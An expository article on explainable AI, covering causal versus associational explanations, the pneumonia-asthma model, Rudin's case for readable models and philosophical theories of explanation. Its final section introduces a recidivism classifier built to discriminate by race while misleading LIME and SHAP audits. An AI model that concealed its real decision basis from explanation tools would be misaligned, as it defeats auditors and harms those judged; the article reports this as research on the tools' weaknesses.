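# Causal and output-based explanations of AI decisions

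## What it means for an explanation of an AI decision to be causal

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of computer science that develops methods for explaining why an AI system produced a given output. Demand for these methods grew as lenders, hospitals and courts adopted models that learn their rules from data, because even the people who build such a model often cannot say how it reached a particular decision. Of the many explanations that sound causal, some do identify causes, but a good number report only that two things tend to occur together. The wording seldom shows which kind of explanation is being given.

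People ask different questions about an AI decision, and an answer to one can be useless as an answer to another. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant with an annual income of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. She may want to know which of these figures counted against her, how the model turned them into a refusal, or what figures would have got her the loan. She may also want to know what to do now, which is as much a question about her salary and savings as about the bank's software. A regulator might ask why most successful applicants are male. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, sorts such questions by their target: the regulator's question concerns the process in the world that generated the data, a question about feature weights concerns the model, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" concerns a single decision.

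The methods fall into a few families, most of which Karimi catalogues. A bank can use a readable model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, whose rule anyone can inspect. Most of the others are post-hoc, meaning that researchers apply them to an existing model. Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its share in one prediction; LIME and SHAP are the best-known tools. Heatmaps do something similar for images by colouring the regions that most affect the label. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would change the model's output. Concept-based explanations measure how much an idea that people use, such as "striped", matters to a prediction, instead of working with single pixels. Self-explanations arrived with language models, which can write accounts of their own answers. Finally, researchers in mechanistic interpretability study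 a network's internal mechanisms and try to establish which parts compute what, and how those parts produce the output.

### Structural causal models

To say which of these methods yield causes, one needs a definition of a cause. The definition that most of this literature uses comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and its basic object is the structural causal model: a set of variables with equations for how each one arises from its causes and from outside factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the formal version, which has four parts:

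- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables V that the model accounts for;
- a function for each variable in V, which takes that variable's direct causes and its own background factors and returns its value;
- a probability distribution over U.

The loan case can be written down in this form with very little machinery. It comes from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*. In thousands of dollars:

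- The model approves if income + 5 × balance is at least 225.
- In the world, balance = 0.3 × income + other factors.
- The applicant has an income of 75 and a balance of 25.

Karimi and colleagues write the bank's rule as the sign of income + 5 × balance − 225, and their worked cases treat a score of exactly 225 as an approval. The applicant's score is 75 + 5 × 25 = 200, so the model refuses her. The savings equation expresses the assumption that people in her position save 30% of their salary. That accounts for 22.5 of her balance, and other factors (a gift, a frugal year) account for the remaining 2.5. The example describes how balances arise and how the bank's model responds to them, but it has no equation for repayment, so it leaves open whether she would have repaid.

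In the savings equation, income helps produce the balance. Simple algebra can rearrange the equation to solve for income, but making a deposit does not raise a person's salary. A structural equation records this causal direction, while an ordinary equation does not.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts the questions people ask of such a model into three levels.

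Association, or seeing, is the lowest level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. It is typically expressed as P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x holds. In Pearl's example, a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. A bank that counts how often its model refused applicants with small balances is working at this level and needs only conventional statistics.

Intervention, or doing, comes next and is written P(y | do(x)). Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. In the equations, do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The loan case shows why this differs from seeing. If a gift from an aunt fixes the applicant's balance, the savings equation is removed and her income stays the same. If a new job fixes her income, the savings equation still applies, so her balance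 changes too. The bank's records don't show this asymmetry, because high incomes and high balances go together in them. Pearl makes the same point with prices. A shop cannot learn from past sales alone what would happen if it doubled a price, because customers would react to the new price and earlier price rises may have happened in different circumstances.

The top level is counterfactuals, or imagining. The expression P(y_x | x′, y′) stands for the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′. One such question is whether the aspirin a patient took stopped their headache. A clinical trial can establish how often aspirin works, but nobody can go back and withhold the tablet from a patient who has already taken it. With a full structural causal model, one can calculate an answer by inferring the outside factors from what actually happened,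 replacing the equation of the variable in question, and running the equations forward with the outside factors unchanged. For the applicant, the first step gives the 2.5 of "other factors", which stays fixed in any structural counterfactual about her income.

Pearl holds that answering a question at any level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a formal version of this claim. They showed that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise technical sense, data from one level leave questions at higher levels unanswered, no matter how much of that data is collected.

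Assumptions do. Suppose that a variable Z affects both X and Y, so that it is a confounder (a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other), and suppose that X and Y have no other common cause. Then

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z).

The formula compares cases with the same value of Z and averages the results over the whole population. Every term on the right-hand side comes from passive observation. Reading the sum as the effect of an intervention relies on the assumed causal structure, and Pearl points out that in this case the data can neither confirm nor refute that structure. In causal inference, even when the formula is exact, how far to trust the answer depends on a judgement about the world made beforehand.

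Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) observe in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* that "counterfactual" has different meanings in causal theory and explainable AI. In causal theory, a structural counterfactual describes the same case under an intervention, including the effects that follow from it. In explainable AI, a counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that receives a different output. The search for that input can vary income and balance independently because it does not use the savings equation, which determines whether the applicant could change one without changing the other. This difference matters in practice to anyone seeking recourse, meaning a way to reverse the refusal.

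### The model or the world

Suppose a researcher enters a larger balance on the refused application, changes nothing else and resubmits it, and the score rises. Has she found a cause?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that changing an algorithm's inputs is a causal intervention. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The two normally match, but a researcher can make them differ, and doing so intervenes on the algorithm in the full sense of do(). The inputs cause the output regardless of what causes what among the people they describe, so a researcher can interpret the result without knowing anything about saving habits. The experiment identifies a cause of the model's output, which Janzing and colleagues note is a property of the technical system and not of the external world.

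Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, call the result of the same operation "inherently association". They define the model intervention effect of a yes-or-no feature as the prediction with the feature set to 1, minus the prediction with it set to 0, while all other features keep their values. In their example, a model predicts drownings from ice-cream sales. Raising the sales figure in the input raises the predicted number of drownings, even though ice-cream sales do not cause drownings.

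The two papers are about different systems, so they don't contradict each other. Changing the sales figure causes the model's prediction to change, but that is no evidence that selling ice cream causes deaths. Much of the confusion about "causal" explanations goes away once the speaker says which system they mean. In the loan example, the weight of 5 on the balance is a causal fact about the bank's model. A loan officer who takes that weight as proof that savings prevent default is making a claim about borrowers. Steady employment might produce both the savings and the repayments, in which case a gift of money would improve the applicant's score without reducing the risk of default.

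The main contribution of Cheng and colleagues is to state conditions under which a feature's effect in a model shows whether it is a cause in the world. The pattern of independences in the data must match the causal graph exactly, and the model must reproduce the conditional probabilities in the data precisely. There must also be no unobserved variables, and no feature may be an effect of the outcome. Under these conditions, a feature has a non-zero average effect in the model if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome. This requires less background knowledge than a complete causal graph, since an expert only has to say which variables come before the outcome. For example, biologists who could not draw the relations among a set of genes do know that gene activity precedes the protein.

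Unobserved causes limit the method. If an unobserved direct cause of the outcome has a stand-in among the features, the method still works but can flag features that are not causes. On partly synthetic data, Cheng and colleagues found few of the false positives that their independence test cannot remove. If the cause has no stand-in, they concede that a causal reading is impossible. Lending looks like such a case, because illness, divorce and redundancy all lead to missed payments, and a bank's application form doesn't cover any of them.

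*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), a study of feature attribution that uses loan applicants among its cases, argues that the claim about the model is the more useful one for most purposes, because most users of these methods are trying to explain the model itself. An applicant who wants to know what to do next is an exception, because her actions take place in the world and affect the model's inputs only afterwards.

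### Outputs or internals

An output-based explanation requires only the ability to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A model's explanation of its own answer may read like a report from inside the system, but it is output, just like the answer. It can convince readers without being faithful, that is, without matching how the model actually reached the answer.

A mechanistic explanation names internal parts and describes what they compute and how they produce the output. The bank's rule has no further mechanism to find, because the mechanism is the formula, which a person can read. A neural network also has a formula, but an enormously long one. Karimi notes that a trained network fits the definition of a structural causal model, with its layers and outputs as the variables and the particular input as the outside factor. Economists and doctors rarely know the equations that govern their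 subject, so the theorem about the three levels constrains them heavily. Anyone who holds a network's weights does have its mechanisms, and Bareinboim and colleagues remark that someone who has the mechanisms can compute any causal quantity from them.

Billions of equations, each exact, do not explain a refused loan in a way a person could use, so Karimi calls for methods that group the network's low-level parts into a small number of variables that people understand. Such a grouping is a hypothesis about the network, and it can be wrong even when all the underlying numbers are right.

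### Association or intervention

Observing a model's internal states often gets no closer to the causes of a decision than changing the model's inputs and measuring how its outputs change. Observation alone cannot establish whether an internal state affected the decision.

In a small example from Janzing and colleagues, observing an input and setting it lead to different conclusions about a model's output. The model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and it outputs the first and ignores the second. In the data the two inputs always agree, and each value occurs half the time. Someone who observes that the second input is 1 therefore knows that the output is 1. But if they set the second input to 1 and let the first vary as usual, the average output is 1/2, the same as without the intervention. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally null if the distribution of the outcome stays the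 same whatever value an intervention gives the feature. By this definition the second input is causally null, even though it perfectly predicts the output in the data.

The same gap between prediction and causation exists inside networks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the three levels to a language model that declines harmful requests. A researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states at one layer and predicts whether the model will decline. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer causes the model to decline. An earlier part of the network might represent another concept that influences both the layer's states and the final behaviour. The layer would then predict the behaviour without causing it, like the ice-cream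 sales.

To get further, the researcher has to intervene, for example by overwriting the internal state and seeing whether the model declines more or less often. A common way to do this is activation patching, which replaces an internal value from one run of the network with the value from another run. A positive result shows that intervening at this point changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. By Joshi and colleagues' standard, it does not justify claiming that she has found *the* mechanism of declining, or that it will hold up against new ways of tricking the model.

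Pearl's patient cannot untake the aspirin, but a researcher can test a counterfactual about a particular model decision by rerunning a deterministic network on the same prompt with one internal value changed. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless hold that counterfactual claims about models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Both can be true if the difficulty lies in interpreting the changed value. The rerun shows what happens when someone overwrites that value, but not whether the value represents "this request is harmful" or something that usually accompanies harmful requests. Joshi and colleagues give an example in which sentiment and topic always shift together in the available text, so a method that learns from those shifts recovers a blend of the two rather than either one alone.

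The three distinctions are therefore independent. The table classifies the conclusion that someone draws from each of a few procedures, most of them from the examples above.

| What someone does | The conclusion concerns | Works from | Evidence for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares refusal rates for past applicants with large and small balances | the model | outputs | association |
| Changes the balance on one application and resubmits it | the model | outputs | intervention |
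| Trains a probe on a network's internal states | the model | internals | association |
| Overwrites an internal state and records the new output | the model | internals | intervention |
| Changes the balance on one application and infers what savings do to repayment | the world | outputs | association |
| Gives randomly chosen people a pay rise and tracks their balances | the world | neither (no model involved) | intervention |

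Resubmitting an altered application appears in two rows of the table. The procedure is the same in both, but the entries in the last column differ because the conclusions differ. The probe is in the same category as the bank's tally of past refusals, even though it has access to the network's internals.

Association is still useful. Karimi, who wants the whole field to rest on causal models, accepts that correlation-based explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. A tally showing that the model refuses one group far more often than another is a good reason to investigate, even though it doesn't identify the cause.

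An explanation that claims to give the reason for a decision must meet a stricter standard. It is causally grounded if it names the system and the variable whose change would alter the decision, and if it is based either on making that change or on a stated causal model. If a bank tells the refused applicant "Your balance was too low", that sentence alone does not meet the standard. It names a variable, but she cannot tell whether the bank means the figure on the form or the money in her account, or whether anyone tested how changing it affects the decision.

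## A pneumonia risk model and what philosophers count as an explanation

In the mid-1990s, a research project at several institutions compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted features. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, and guessing gives 0.5. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to try on patients.

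Their reason came from a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept their death rate low.

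The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from a neural network, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So the project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let the researchers see the weight and change it.

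### A model made of 56 graphs

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model meant to be both accurate and readable. The data cover 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Each patient has 46 features, such as age, asthma, blood test results and chest X-ray findings. The team trained its models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

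A generalized additive model gives every feature its own curve, reads the patient's value off each curve and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ_j f_j(x_j)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, f_j is the curve for feature j, and g converts the probability into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that the features' contributions add up. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Curves fit this problem better because the risk from age, for instance, is flat from 18 to 50 and climbs quickly from 66 to 90.

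Some features matter in combination, so Caruana and colleagues used an extended version called a GA2M, which adds a term f_ij(x_i, x_j) for selected pairs. A reader can inspect each pair as a heat map. The 46 features form 1,035 pairs, and the training procedure kept ten of them. One of the ten combines age with cancer. Predicted risk is highest for the youngest cancer patients, whereas it rises with age among everyone else. The model therefore consists of 56 graphs and a baseline.

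Anyone with the graphs and a calculator can reproduce a prediction. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. The age curve adds roughly 0.35 for an 86-year-old and subtracts about 0.25 for a 40-year-old. If all their other terms are zero, the predicted risks are 13.6% and 8.0%.

Caruana and colleagues compared this model with two less readable methods, random forests and LogitBoost, which each combine many small models. They also ran all the methods on a larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

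| Method | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model did best on pneumonia and practically tied for first place on readmission. But the differences are small, and the table doesn't include a neural network. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia dataset, a margin at least as large as the GA2M's lead. Size also limits readability. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues listed only the six that added most to each of three patients' risk.

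The graphs for the pneumonia data show several oddities. The heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because whoever recorded the data entered normal heart rates as zero, which left no patients in that range. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lower the predicted risk, perhaps because such patients also get earlier and more aggressive care. The asthma graph shows the pattern that kept the original project's neural networks out of clinical trials.

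### What the asthma term measures

The asthma term describes a causal effect within the model. If someone changes the asthma entry from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest of the record alone, the predicted risk falls. The model estimates P(death | asthma, other features) among people who received whatever care hospitals gave them at the time. But the hospital wants to know what would happen to patients, and a decision about admission depends on P(death | do(send home), asthma, other features). None of the 46 features records treatment, so we cannot tell from the data how these two probabilities differ.

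Intensive care lies on the causal path from a history of asthma, through the hospital's admission practice, to survival. It is not a confounder, since it did not cause anyone's asthma. Under that practice, having asthma may have improved a patient's chances by getting her into intensive care, but the benefit would vanish once the hospital began sending asthmatic patients home on the model's advice. The model's asthma term also does not measure the overall effect of asthma under the old practice, because the model has separate terms for wheezing and blood oxygen, which asthma can affect. Caruana and colleagues warn that their models rest on correlation, and that a curve can change if someone adds or removes other features and retrains the model.

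They propose either deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Both repairs rely on medical knowledge that the data lack. An expert can be confident that the redrawn term should be positive, but the records provide no estimate of how large it should be. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a more recent additive model, similarly warns against treating the model's learned rules as causal or diagnostic thresholds until specialists have validated them.

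### Rudin's argument for readable models

Caruana (2017) described to a conference audience a hypothetical model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95. He said a hospital could not safely use it unless a human expert could first understand and edit it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, extended this view into a general argument against post-hoc methods, which approximate a model that nobody can understand.

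Her central argument is that any post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model everywhere would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

Matching a model's outputs isn't enough to explain it either. Rudin considers models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Most use age and criminal history but not race, which correlates with both in the available data. A rule that cites race could therefore reproduce many of the predictions while misdescribing how the model made them. She argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted its own simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race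 mattered in the fitted model, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS.

Rudin also rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. Her main exhibit is a list of three rules produced by an algorithm called CORELS. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

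For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS finds such lists by minimising the share of training cases a list misclassifies plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, a rule stays only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of those items, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error.

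She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version of the proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well readable methods perform on the same task.

COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could read it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that three rules can match a secret questionnaire, but it is weaker evidence that they can match a complicated model. Rudin does cite evidence that simple and complicated methods predict re-arrest about equally well.

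Later evidence mostly supports her about data in tables, like the pneumonia records. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compared an additive model with pair terms to about 30 other methods on 300 such datasets. The additive model ranked in the top third but was not the best. The researchers also removed whole regions from 40 datasets before training, then tested the models on those regions. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading method that combines many decision trees. But the process that generated the data stayed the same in these tests. Sending asthmatic patients home would change that process, so this robustness would not protect them.

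The trade-off is real in other places. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on many features acting together. A model that anyone can plot may also still be hard to interpret. Koike's *BAM* (2026) says that the pair graphs of standard GA2Ms often have contours so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike replaces each pair graph with a single smooth hump of adjustable shape. On six datasets, this matched the accuracy of additive models without pairs and came close to that of GA2Ms.

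Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) give a different reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defending post-hoc methods directly. They accept that these methods only approximate a model's reasoning, but point out that human experts' accounts of their own judgements often fail to match how they reached them, and people rely on those accounts anyway. An approximation can still help users predict how changing the inputs will change the output, which Hatherley and colleagues call functional understanding. They cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when the AI system came with heatmaps than with the black-box system alone. They also report studies with the opposite result, including one in which people and AI systems did worse together with explanations than without them.

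The pneumonia case partly supports both sides. A post-hoc summary of the neural network might well have revealed its asthma pattern, and Rudin concedes a similar point about a network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images. But the researchers mainly feared patterns nobody had thought to look for, and a complete set of graphs is much more useful for finding those than an approximation that may leave some out. Neither approach supplies the fact about intensive care, which the doctors already knew and had reason to mention once they saw the graph.

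### Explanation as derivation

Philosophers of science have several theories of what an explanation must contain. In the pneumonia case, there are two things to explain. If an asthmatic patient went to intensive care and recovered, we can ask why the model gave her a low risk score and why she survived.

The modern debate began with Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, making more room for the mercury, and then the mercury warms and expands even more. This account combines general laws about heat and expansion with facts about the particular thermometer, and what happened follows logically from the two together. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions:

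- The description of the event must follow logically from the premises.
- The premises must include general laws, and the derivation must need them.
- Observation or experiment must be able to test the premises, at least in principle.
- The premises must be true.

An explanation that meets these conditions could also have predicted the event, had someone put it together in time.

The patient's risk score fits this pattern almost perfectly, since it follows from her 46 features and the model's graphs, but it is unclear whether the graphs count as a law. Philosophers still disagree about what separates laws from generalisations that just happen to be true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts. One of Hempel's examples is a school board whose members all happen to be bald, which does not explain why any one of them is bald. The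 graphs hold without exception, but only for this model, and an expert can redraw them.

Her survival is harder to explain, because some patients with asthma do die. Hempel later allowed explanations based on statistical laws, provided that they make the event highly probable. "Most pneumonia patients with asthma survive, and she had asthma" meets this condition, so a bare correlation could pass as an explanation without any mention of intensive care. Hempel also required the explanation to take account of whatever else is known to affect the probability. A doctor who knew how hospitals treated asthma would therefore have to reject this explanation, but someone who had only the dataset would not. The death of a patient with a predicted risk of 14% would have no explanation of this kind, because that outcome was improbable.

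The best-known objection concerns a flagpole. We can deduce the length of its shadow from the pole's height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics. We can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The pneumonia model has the same problem. An analyst could deduce whether a patient's record lists asthma from her risk score and her other 45 features, even though the score does not cause asthma.

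### Explanation by causes

Wesley Salmon concluded that explanations must identify causes. In his early work, he dropped the requirement that an explanation make the event highly probable and asked only that it cite factors that change the event's probability. This allowed explanations of unlikely deaths, and asthma would count as relevant to survival. But a falling barometer also changes the probability of a storm without causing one. In *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), Salmon therefore required an explanation to trace the physical processes and interactions that lead to the event. For the patient, these include her transfer to intensive care and the effects of the treatment on her body, none of which the 56 graphs describe. For the score, an explanation that met Salmon's requirement would describe electrical events in a computer, which would be accurate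 but of no use to a doctor.

In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) cite Salmon for the view that satisfactory explanations are causal. They treat each input of a model like a medical treatment and estimate its average effect on the model's output. Applied to the pneumonia model, a method of this kind should correctly report that the asthma entry lowers the score. But Salmon was writing about why events in the world occur, and that result does not explain why the patient survived.

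James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties explanation to intervention. On his account, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. An explanation should answer "what if things had been different" questions, using a generalisation that holds under at least some interventions. The pneumonia model can be used to answer such questions about its own scores without error. For example, the patient's score would have been higher without the asthma entry. But if a doctor asks what would have happened had the hospital sent her home, the low score is the wrong answer, because the link between asthma and survival fails under the intervention the hospital was considering. Woodward's test identifies the model's flaw better than the demand for a derivation does, and it doesn't require anyone to trace every physical process.

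Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), ask for more detail than Woodward does. They hold that much of science explains by describing mechanisms, which are entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain change. The mechanism behind the score is simple and fully visible. The program looks up 56 values, adds them to the baseline and converts the sum into a probability. The mechanism behind the survival involves hospital staff, lungs, bacteria and drugs, and no part of the model corresponds to it. With a neural network, even the mechanism behind the score is hard to describe, because it has too many steps, each too small to mean anything to a person. Philosophers who write about causal abstraction ask when a simpler description of such a system still truly describes its mechanism.

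### Explanation as an answer to someone

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the question depends on context. A why-question has a topic, a set of alternatives that the asker has in mind, and a standard of relevance. He reversed the flagpole example by describing a man who built a tower just high enough for its shadow to cover a certain terrace at sunset, so that the shadow helps to explain the tower's height.

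A doctor who asks why this patient has a lower risk score than a similar patient should hear about the model's asthma term. The patient's family, asking why she survived when others died, should hear about intensive care. An auditor might ask why the model treats asthma as protective. It does so because the training data reflect the effects of treatment but don't record which patients received it.

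Critics object that van Fraassen places almost no limits on what may count as relevant, so that nearly anything could explain anything. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, suggest calling a theory thoroughly pragmatic only if it gives context a role that can't be removed by spelling the context out. Answering the hospital questions doesn't require such a theory, because the facts determine the answer once the asker has said which system she means and what she is comparing.

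Peter Lipton held that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, one must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. Suppose another patient, who did not have asthma, was not admitted to intensive care and died. Intensive care then explains why the first patient survived and the second did not. The first patient's asthma could also explain the difference, because it got her admitted. "She survived because she had asthma" may therefore be a true contrastive explanation, but a doctor who used it to decide whom to send home would be making a dangerous mistake.

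### Philosophy applied to AI

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which draws on both psychology and philosophy, is the most widely used work connecting this literature to AI. Miller reviewed research on how people explain things to one another. He found that they ask for contrasts, pick out one or two causes from many, care more about causes than about probabilities, and adapt what they say to the listener. By these standards, 56 graphs are a poor explanation and "low risk because of her asthma" is a good one, even though the latter could get patients killed. Miller's findings describe what people will accept as an explanation, so a designer who follows them still has to check that the chosen cause affects the patient's actual risk and not only the model's prediction.

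Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a model's complexity limits what we can learn about the world from it less than a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. The pneumonia model shows that even a very simple model can have this problem, since its asthma term misleads because the link between a score and the risk of an untreated patient is missing. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise separates understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon, and uses the distinction to defend post-hoc methods in scientific research.

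Other philosophers apply Woodward's criteria to AI systems. Stefan Buijsman holds that an explanation of an output should contain a generalisation that shows what the output would be in other cases. The explanation is deeper if it is more accurate, covers more cases or uses more abstract variables. By this measure, the model's age curve is deeper than the statement that a patient of 50 would have scored lower, because the curve covers every age. Sam Baron concludes that counterfactual explanations can, within limits, provide causal understanding in the sense of Pearl and Woodward.

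All of this assumes that explaining means giving causes. Miller explicitly left non-causal explanation out of his survey, and Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, criticises the field for also neglecting it. In her example, an algorithm rejects a job applicant, Nora. Nora can ask which of her features caused the rejection or correlated with it. She can also ask which statistical assumptions and which measure of success shaped the algorithm, what part the training data played, and why the designers described her by these features and not others. Kasirzadeh argues that answering only the first kind of question will not tell Nora, or the public, whether to accept such decisions.

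Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, adds an example from insurance. The law of large numbers, a theorem about averages, helps explain why an insurer with more policyholders is less likely to run out of money. She also argues that an algorithm's design helps explain its outputs, because most learning algorithms search for the settings that minimise some measure of error.

An interventionist can account for part of this. Designers could have chosen a different measure of error or different training data, and the outputs might then have changed, so these choices look like ordinary, earlier causes. Theorems are different, because nobody can change the law of large numbers and observe the effect on insurers.

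The pneumonia study contains an explanation of this mathematical kind. Rule learning, logistic regression and the GA2M work in different ways, but all three predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. They agreed because each method rewards accurate prediction of the recorded deaths, and asthmatic patients died less often in those records. This explains the agreement better than tracing the causes through each training run separately. Any sufficiently flexible method with the same goal would tend to find the same pattern, whatever steps it took. Replacing one accurate method with another would therefore not have made the model safe for patients with asthma.

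## A recidivism classifier built to fool LIME and SHAP

Rudin objected that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere and that users cannot tell where. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how large the errors can be. It presented a classifier that decides by race which defendants are high-risk, but is designed so that LIME and SHAP usually name something else as the main reason. The design exploits how both tools gather evidence.

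### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Its premise is that even a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case, just as a curve looks straight under enough magnification. To explain one prediction, LIME goes through four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the input. In a text it deletes random words, in an image it greys out random patches, and in a row of a table it adds random noise to the numbers.
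2. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between copy z and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. It fits a linear model g to the weighted results, using only a handful of features, so as to make Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible. Here f is the model under study.

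The coefficients of g are the explanation. LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. With 5,000 altered copies of the input, LIME explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows why people found LIME useful. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out messages right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", which nobody could have told from the accuracy figure alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

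Ribeiro and colleagues also say where LIME can fail. If the model curves sharply even close to the case, no straight line describes it faithfully, although LIME can measure and report how well its line fits the altered copies. LIME can also fail if the chosen components don't capture what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which greying out patches will not reveal. *ABLE* (2025), a paper on a rival local method, points out that LIME draws its copies at random, so the explanation depends to a large extent on which ones it draws.

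### How SHAP works

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory. In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is there. In SHAP the features are the team, and the earnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

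Let F be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the model's expected output when we know only the features in S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The second bracket is the change in the expected output when we learn feature i after the features in S. The factorials average that change over every order in which we could learn the features.

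A made-up risk score adds 2 points for each prior offence and 6 points if the defendant is under 25, and these two features are unrelated in the population. Defendants have two prior offences on average, and half of them are under 25, so the average score is 4 + 3 = 7. A defendant under 25 with five prior offences scores 10 + 6 = 16, which is 9 points above the average. Prior offences receive 2 × (5 − 2) = 6 of those points, and age receives 6 × (1 − 0.5) = 3. In any linear model with unrelated features, each feature receives its weight multiplied by its value minus its average.

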